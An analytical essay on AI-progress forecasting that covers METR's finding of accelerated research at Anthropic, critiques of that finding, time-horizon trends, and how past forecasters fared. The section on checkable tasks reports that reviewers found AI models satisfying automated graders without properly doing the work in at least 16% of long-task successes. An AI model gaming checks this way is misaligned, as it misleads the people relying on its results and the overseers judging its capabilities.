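Greenblatt assumes that research produces about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs produce the rest, so

overall pace = ⅔ × research speed + ⅓

With four times the labour and no extra computing, research goes about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress takes about 5.3 times the labour.

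The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers a labour exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would make the required acceleration 3.7x or 21x respectively. The two-thirds figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

Cotra (2026) reaches a higher requirement in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic assessment or see the unredacted version. She starts from the idea that doubling overall progress would require software improvements to come two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, the labour acceleration must be the square of that, or about 4x to 9x. She then raises it to about 10x because faster progress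 uses up the easy ideas sooner. At 10x, each researcher would in effect have ten days for every calendar day.

Her last step implies that Anthropic would need more and more help from AI just to keep progressing at twice the old rate. So if METR returned in a year and found the pace still at 2x, that wouldn't mean AI had stopped getting better at research.

### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. By 22 November he was much less comfortable with them and thought people were changing their minds too quickly.

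#### Computing for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but Tadepalli points out that it didn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. If experimental compute were at twice its usual trend, Greenblatt's model would predict 1.24 times the usual pace with no extra help from AI. He also thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more compute.

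In a follow-up a week later, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculated that allowing for this reduces AI's share to below 50%. The following table uses Greenblatt's equations to show how. Each row is a combination that would double overall progress, ignoring the fact that ideas get harder to find.

| Labour acceleration | Experimental computing compared with trend | Pace from the labour acceleration alone |
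|---|---|---|
| 5.3x | 1x | 2.0x |
| 3x | 2x | 1.55x |
| 2.5x | 2.5x | 1.44x |
| 1.3x | 5.6x | 1.10x |

If Anthropic increased labour and experimental computing by the same factor, both would need to be 2.5 times their usual level. The increase in labour alone would then have raised the pace by 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's "below 50%".

This seems the strongest of his objections to the 1.7x. Cotra's calculation doesn't answer it, because she assumes that experimental computing stayed on trend. AI may still have caused the acceleration, if Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers more productive. But that matters less for a forecast, because better AI can keep increasing L, whereas a company can't keep raising its experimental computing further above trend without getting more chips or taking them from training and customers.

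#### Staff who say they are 12 times faster

Anthropic's staff have used emoji reactions in informal Slack polls to report how much the latest model speeds up their work. By October 2026 the reported speedup had reached 12x, which Cotra found surprisingly close to the 10x she thought necessary.

Tadepalli thinks a figure of that size is implausible. Even with a true labour acceleration of 7x, he calculates, a company should prefer losing 91% of its experimental computing, or 98% of its researchers, to losing frontier AI. The 91% follows from Greenblatt's equation, in which a sevenfold fall in L does as much damage as a nearly elevenfold fall in C. The 98% is larger because hiring more people is a poor substitute for making the same people faster. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept either trade. He wrote his own review of METR's report in eight hours instead of a week, a fivefold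 speed-up, but doesn't believe that AI makes him five times as productive in general. He also suspects that someone willing to say "12 times as productive" would hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

Other evidence supports his distrust. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2026, 130 of the company's research staff gave a median estimate of about 4x as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI. Greenblatt's best guess for the real labour acceleration a month later was about 1.55x. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that it provided little evidence about risk.

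But an exaggerated number can still reflect a large effect. If Greenblatt's guess was right, the true added speed was 0.55, and staff, who reported 3, overstated it by a factor of five or six. If they still exaggerate the added speed by as much, 12x means about 3x. In the table, a 3x labour acceleration with twice the usual experimental computing would double overall progress. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.55x. That is less than the AI Futures Project's 1.7x, but more than the 1.15–1.3x that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected for the year.

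The objection also weakens Cotra's supporting calculation more than METR's conclusion, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Lifland and colleagues say self-reports may be too optimistic.

#### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

OpenAI asked its researchers a better question, about what they would give up to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing or 40% of its headcount. He calculates that these answers imply a labour acceleration of only about 1.3x and an overall research pace of 1.10x to 1.12x. He expects the true effect to be slightly higher.

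A question about trade-offs makes people consider how much the help is worth, so these answers are probably more trustworthy than emoji responses. They exclude any help from GPT-5.2 itself, but this matters less than it might seem because METR also compares the present with a period that ended in October 2025. A bigger problem is that OpenAI's researchers may benefit less from AI than Anthropic's do. Respondents may also be unwilling to give up 90% of their colleagues, even hypothetically.

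The last row of the table gives another reason to doubt the 1.3x figure for Anthropic. If it were right, the company would have needed more than five times its usual computing for experiments to double its pace of progress. Either it used that much, or other causes were unusually strong, or AI helps more than the survey suggests, or progress didn't double.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot experiment that measured people's performance instead of asking for opinions. Two METR researchers randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

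The pilot compares two models with each other, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. But the task has a clear score and takes a day, which suits AI well. A researcher who spends half her week deciding what to work on would presumably gain less. The pilot is modest evidence that 1.3x is too low for some research work, but little evidence of whether 12x is possible for all of it.

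#### Google DeepMind's return

If AI help with research were now decisive, the companies with the best internal models should be pulling ahead. Tadepalli had expected this and had ruled out Google DeepMind as a contender. But its new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks in autumn 2026, even though the company's published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. He takes this as evidence that AI help isn't yet critical to which company leads.

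He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, stresses that companies have stronger models than they sell, and that the acceleration is visible only when those models are included. Catching up can also be easier than leading, because a follower already knows what is possible. And if AI is speeding up all three companies by similar amounts, they could stay close together while all moving faster. So although DeepMind's return is decent evidence against one company pulling far ahead, it is only weak evidence about the pace of the whole field.

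### Whether skill at AI research carries over

Suppose METR is right and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives in 2027. The AI Futures Project treats getting from a SAR to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI) as a matter of more AI research, so anything that speeds up research brings both SAR and TED-AI closer. Mowshowitz makes the same assumption when he writes that a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI and so quickly gets a TED-AI. Patel also relies on this assumption for his 2030 forecast.

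People who expect superintelligence to arrive late usually reject the claim that faster AI research points to it, so Tadepalli thinks METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. He finds their view plausible but hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

Their argument is mostly about information. An AI researcher can run an experiment in a data centre and get a score, but can't find out there whether a change of dose harms elderly patients, whether a negotiator has misjudged the other side, or whether a pupil will remember a lesson next year. Someone has to gather that information from patients, diplomats and schools, often slowly, and its owners may not want to share it. A SAR could then build AI that was excellent at learning but had too little information to learn from.

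People who expect an early date reply that a better researcher would find ways to learn more from less data. Human experts show that this is possible. A diplomat may take part in only a few dozen important negotiations in her career, so she gets feedback as slowly as the AI would, and the AI only has to do better than she does. Learning from few examples is also itself an AI research problem. A SAR could work on it entirely within a data centre, for instance by testing how quickly each new design masters programming languages and games it has never seen.

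That reply is good, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. The diplomat learns from much more than how her negotiations turn out. She watches faces, hears gossip and asks colleagues what went wrong, and little of this is written down. A design that learns new games quickly may also be mediocre at diplomacy, and its makers would find that out only by trying it.

#### One general skill or many separate ones

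TED-AI is harder to achieve than a SAR because it has to master virtually every field instead of just one. How much harder depends on whether success in one field makes success in the others more likely. Suppose that, once a SAR exists, AI has a 90% chance of mastering each of ten other fields within a year. If each field requires its own data and trials, so the outcomes are independent, the chance of mastering all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If "virtually all" allows one failure, the chance rises to about 74%. If success in every field instead depends on one general ability to learn efficiently, AI would master either all ten or none, and the chance of mastering all ten would be 90%.

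People who expect superintelligence soon tend to believe in something like the general ability, while those who expect it later tend to believe in the separate obstacles. The truth could easily lie between these views. AI might quickly master law, finance and engineering design, which have plenty of written records, but take years longer to master nursing management or diplomacy. Whether that would count as superintelligence depends on how strictly one reads "virtually all".

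Revenue is one of the few measures that covers many kinds of work. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 he had data for. This may not reflect a sharp acceleration in usefulness. He explains that the combined rate rises even if neither Anthropic nor OpenAI speeds up, because Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and Anthropic is becoming a larger part of the total. A lot of the revenue could also come from programmers, in which case it would be weak evidence of progress in diplomacy.

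### What time horizons add

Another measure of AI's progress is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete, in hours of human work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a guide to the measurements, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success as of October 2026. METR first reported about 14.5 hours, then corrected a statistical mistake in March.

Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), or grown about sevenfold a year (range five to eleven). *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an update in early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from trial and error, took up a sizable part of the companies' computing budgets.

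If the horizon keeps doubling every 129 days from Opus 4.6's release in February 2026, it will reach about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, at the end of 2027. It would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in about September 2028, with a confidence interval from spring 2028 to spring 2029. A SAR could therefore arrive in 2027 only if growth speeds up or three-month tasks are long enough.

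Time horizons can't show whether growth has already sped up, because METR lists none for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Metavert's table has no frontier model newer than Opus 4.6, so it ends early in the period when METR found the acceleration at Anthropic. METR has published a post on how the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

#### Why success at checkable tasks may mislead

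The tasks are mainly software tasks that a computer can mark. Reviewers judged that in at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, the AI had satisfied the marking program without properly doing the work. A model that appears to succeed on 50% of these longer tasks would therefore really succeed on at most 42%.

A correction of that size would delay a milestone by only a few weeks on the current trend. The behaviour is more worrying for the second question. If an AI learns by trial and error to satisfy a check, it will do the job well only where the check is good. People can write better tests for software, but in management or diplomacy the check may be a person's opinion of a plausible report, and years may pass before anyone finds out that the plan was bad. Skill at passing tests would then carry over to other fields more easily than skill at doing the work.

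Horizons for 80% success are shorter than those for 50%, but both have grown at about the same rate. An employer who needs more reliable AI should therefore face a fairly constant extra wait, at least for this kind of task. This mildly supports an early date, since it suggests that reliability isn't falling further behind, but it doesn't show the same for work that can't be graded automatically.

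### What would change people's minds

Anthropic already has the figures that would settle much of the first question. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the company, and a regulator or a second evaluator could ask for the same numbers. People who doubt that AI is doing most of the work should change their minds if:

- Anthropic's experimental computing turns out to have stayed close to its usual trend.
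- Anthropic's researchers, asked OpenAI's question, would sacrifice most of their computing to keep frontier AI.
- METR finds a similar acceleration at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the figure for all developers rises from 1.4x towards 2x.

The opposite results should move the AI Futures Project towards later dates. Finding that computing power for experiments was at several times its trend would be especially strong evidence for later dates, because it would explain the surprise in November without much help from AI.

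Evidence on the second question has to come from outside software. The best evidence for an early date would be a model that improved a lot at long, messy jobs without anyone collecting new data from those jobs or training it on them. If AI research kept accelerating for a year while progress at such jobs stayed on its old trend, that would favour a late date. Stronger evidence for a late date would be a SAR that had existed for a year without producing AI that beats experts in most other professions. But if the early camp is right about how quickly a SAR leads to TED-AI, anyone who waits to see whether this happens will get the answer only when TED-AI has already arrived.

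## Which forecasters have been right so far

Nobody can score a forecast of superintelligence yet, but people have been forecasting AI for almost seventy years, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. Sceptics tend to cite forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s, which gave dates that were much too early, while people who expect superintelligence soon cite those from the past few years, which mostly gave dates that were too late.

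### Simon, Minsky and Good

In a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell, a fellow founder of AI research, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics took seriously. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints the predictions. The one about chess came true after 40 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

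Simon went further in 1960, writing that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of "doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources for Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate this prediction. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. But that qualification is about which jobs would be worth automating, so Simon still seems to have been badly wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980.

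Others made similar mistakes. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote that people would "substantially" solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to set off an explosion in science would exist by 1978. By 1970 he had changed the date to about 1994. That year *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". This is the most extreme quotation from the period, but it is poor evidence because Minsky denied saying it and the article contains other obvious errors.

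Many researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. About three in five therefore expected it by 2022, which was too early on most definitions.

The first AI researchers were optimistic partly because they believed that playing great chess required the core of human intelligence, so a program that mastered chess would lead to everything else, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. People who now expect superintelligence soon hope that skill at AI research will lead to other abilities in a similar way. Their case is better because a program with that skill could design its successor, unlike a chess program, but the precedent is a good reason to ask for evidence that the skill carries over to other tasks.

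### Armstrong and Sotala's study

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to measure past forecasts. It used 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Of the 62 it counted as expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and seemed to favour dates far enough away to be safe but near enough to be interesting.

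Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups because they sometimes gave reasons and sometimes relied on their own authority. Sotala (2016), in a piece with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

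When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of the dates predicted by people working specifically on AGI were 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those predicted by other AI researchers.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate problem with the comparison to failed predictions. Suppose that in 1992 one person predicted AI in 10 years and another predicted it in 30. By 2012 only the first would have failed. Failed predictions are therefore disproportionately short-range, so their resemblance to the whole collection doesn't show that recent predictions are just as bad.

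AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries from its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, leaving 65 predictions. People writing before and after 2000 put AI about the same number of years away. This is weak evidence that they weren't responding to progress, because someone who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in any year would also keep giving the same number of years. Public statements gave dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. This difference is more useful today, since it suggests that people who expect AI sooner are more likely to announce their dates.

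### Researchers' short-range forecasts

AI Impacts also asked researchers in its surveys to predict when AI would reach narrower milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander scored the predictions for 32 of these milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly*, a few months after ChatGPT came out. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did very well, with six of their dates too early and six too late.

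The researchers who answered the same questions in 2022 badly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Nine milestones arrived sooner than they had predicted and none arrived later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones three months after the survey, although researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. They even predicted that AI would master tournament poker in 2027, when it had already done so in 2019.

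Alexander suspects that many researchers chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of estimating a date. Someone who always answers "six years" would be right about a milestone that arrives in 2022 if she was asked in 2016, but six years off if she was asked in 2022. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, about half as much as it would have if everyone had given the same number of years both times. So the success of the 2016 survey may have been partly luck.

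Some forecasts were too early. In 2016 researchers expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, but it could do neither when Alexander wrote.

### Todd's scores

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of progress with forecasts that he and several groups had made. Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

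| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
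| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Two of his own formal forecasts badly underestimated the pace of progress. His only forecast that may turn out too high is $225 billion in combined revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026.

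The programming forecasts were particularly poor. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to reach 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 matched that soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so each problem changes the score by almost seven points. The exact score therefore shouldn't be taken seriously, but the small number of problems hardly explains an error of five years.

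Forecasters were still predicting progress that was too slow in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute told its panel that the time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. If Todd is right that the horizon is on track to reach six hours at the end of 2026, and it keeps doubling every 129 days, it will reach eight hours around the end of February 2027.

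Todd thinks his forecasts were too slow partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether that would last. They were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also now treats a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as equal to one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

The superforecasters' reputation doesn't seem to be a strong reason to trust their forecasts about AI. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* recounts that, in a 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate in that tournament, and that individually neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. However,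 many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favours such rules.

*Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* reports that in August 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said powerful AI was on track to be "buildable" by the end of 2026, which was 16 months away. Under Todd's rule, company leaders' predictions take one to three times as long as they expect, which would put the real date between December 2026 and August 2029. Nobody has tested the rule on forecasts this long or milestones this hard. The word "buildable" will also make Clark's prediction difficult to score, because a company can claim that it could have built something it didn't.

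### The mathematics forecast

The biggest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes. The same day, Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines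 of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day.

Other forecasters also expected a longer wait, though not always by as much. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7% for the end of 2027. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, but it had only 17 forecasters and a harder condition, which was an independent solution published in a peer-reviewed journal.

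One event can't show that 7% or 10% was a bad estimate, since unlikely events sometimes happen. But these forecasters had also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, programming and time horizons, so bad luck seems an unlikely explanation.

Armstrong and Sotala used solving the Riemann hypothesis as their example of something whose date nobody could predict. They argued that people can predict how long hard work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. If superintelligence also depends on new ideas, their argument implies that forecasts should cover a very wide range of dates, not that it will arrive late.

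AI solved problems that no mathematician had been able to solve while it still struggled to run a shop, which was an extreme case of Moravec's paradox. This counts against both those who reasoned in 2024 that AI must be decades from great mathematics and those who now reason that an AI capable of great mathematics must be close to doing everything else.

### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* contained many predictions specific enough to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%.

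The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion a year when the real figure was about $20 billion. It predicted that OpenAI would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, but the company didn't reach that valuation until October. It was much too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025 when the best was 74.5%. AI was also helping programmers less than predicted, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping them at the start.

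The average depends on how one calculates it. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging them, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider that method worse. They were assessing their own predictions, though they published the spreadsheet. The result for time horizons also depends on the baseline, since progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

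A pace of 65% is quite good for such an aggressive scenario. *AI 2027* puts superintelligence at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take 49 months, until May 2029, and at 75% it would take 43 months, until November 2028. This arithmetic assumes that events follow the scenario, only more slowly. But nearly all the scenario's most disputed events happen in 2027, so the grades so far cover only the easier predictions.

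#### Moving out and back

The authors' own dates moved later during 2025 and have moved earlier since. The table gives their even-odds dates unless it states a probability.

| When | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Kokotajlo, TED-AI | Lifland, Automated Coder | Lifland, TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2028 | – | – |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | December 2030 | 2032 | January 2035 |
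| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | – | January 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | By the end of 2027 | Over 50% before 2029 | By the end of 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |

The authors think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and their model puts automated coding before it. The November dates for the Automated Coder follow from this.

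Good forecasters change their forecasts as evidence arrives, but the direction of their next change shouldn't be predictable, because if it were, they would already have made it. By that standard, Metaculus did worse than Kokotajlo. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that Metaculus's date for general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 in two years. Because the date kept moving in the same direction, its forecasters were probably reacting too slowly to the evidence.

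Moving out and back could be a sign of reacting too much. There is a rough way to check. If a good forecaster starts with a probability p₀ and revises it until the answer is known, then on average

sum of squared changes = p₀ × (1 − p₀)

For a forecast that starts at 50%, the squared changes should add up to 0.25 on average. Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 implied roughly a 50% chance of TED-AI by 2028. His estimate fell to 27% in early 2026 and was back above 50% in November. Squaring those two changes of 0.23 and adding them gives about 0.11. That is more than two-fifths of the expected total, and he is about as uncertain as when he began. This is mild evidence of overreaction, but a good forecaster who happened to receive mixed evidence could easily follow the same path.

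When Kokotajlo and colleagues revised their forecasts in April 2026, they cited new results from METR, which had measured three more models and revised its method. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total change. Nobody can measure the required horizon, and he lowered it because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The November change, by contrast, followed a measurement that was very unlikely under his own forecasting model.

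His revisions seem to be partly responses to new evidence and partly noise. His median could easily move by another two years, which wouldn't contradict his forecasts because they cover such a wide range of dates.

### The sceptics' predictions

Sceptics have made some clear mistakes. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Marcus may still win his bet with Miles Brundage, which runs until the end of 2027.

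The mathematician Daniel Litt was more careful. In a July 2025 comment quoted in Willison (2025), he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not". The proof came 16 months later. But Litt was arguing against reading too much into AI's Olympiad results, and he allowed that the remaining obstacles might soon be gone. He was right that those results didn't make the proof certain, though anyone who took him to mean that it was far away was badly misled.

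Erdil's expectation that revenue growth would slow has done poorly so far. Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow economic effects has done well, because AI hasn't yet had large effects on employment or GDP. But most forecasters expected the same, including Todd, who thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result does little to show whether people who expect superintelligence soon are better or worse forecasters than those who don't.

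### From next year's benchmark to superintelligence

If people with early dates had predicted recent progress much better than people with late ones, that would be a good reason to trust the early dates. Epoch AI looked for such a difference in a survey of 421 people who forecast AI's progress during 2025. Most were fairly junior and had found the survey through AI Digest, a publication about AI's capabilities. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so even the "late" group had early dates by most standards.

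As a group they did well on benchmarks:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
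| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These results qualify Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress. The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and overestimated progress on a third. Epoch AI's writer also overestimated progress, personally expecting FrontierMath scores to pass 50% during 2025.

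People who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, while those who expected it later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. The difference is small, and a gap at least this big would appear about 39% of the time if the groups were equally good (p = 0.39). The early group made more aggressive forecasts, which presumably helped on Cybench and hurt on SWE-bench Verified.

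A forecast date for superintelligence depends on how fast AI is improving and how much further it has to improve. Benchmark scores mostly test forecasts of the speed. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil could expect similar scores next year and still give very different dates, because Erdil thinks the scores are weaker evidence of progress towards replacing people than Lifland does. Suppose AI is at 100 on some index and gains 10 points a year. A forecaster who thinks superintelligence needs 120 points will expect it in two years, and one who thinks it needs 300 will expect it in 20 years, but both will correctly predict a score of 110 next year.

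Evidence favours one forecaster over another only if they assigned it different probabilities. If two forecasters made the same accurate forecasts of benchmark scores for ten years, the results wouldn't favour either of them.

*Against credulous AI hype* makes the stronger criticism that few benchmarks are backed by research showing that they measure what they are supposed to, and that their answers leak into the training data of new models. Leaks could inflate scores on SWE-bench, but they can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no answer to leak. Still, even a perfectly valid test of mathematics wouldn't show how much AI still has to learn about other things.

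Forecasters also get feedback on their benchmark predictions within months, which helps them improve. Armstrong and Sotala listed feedback as one of the main conditions for good expert judgement, but people forecasting superintelligence get none until it is too late to be useful. Someone can become very good at predicting next year's benchmark scores without getting better at judging which score would indicate superintelligence.

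Correcting the long-range forecasts for errors in the short-range ones gives different dates for AGI, depending on which errors are used. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath to take about five years to reach 97%, and it took about one to reach 94%. In spring 2026 the superforecasters expected AGI in 21 years. If that wait were too long by the same factor of five, AGI would arrive around 2030. But forecasters have been roughly right about GDP and employment, and a correction based on those forecasts would leave the date at 2047. Choosing between the corrections requires knowing whether AGI will arrive as quickly as benchmark scores have risen or as slowly as the economy changes, which is much of what the forecasters disagree about.
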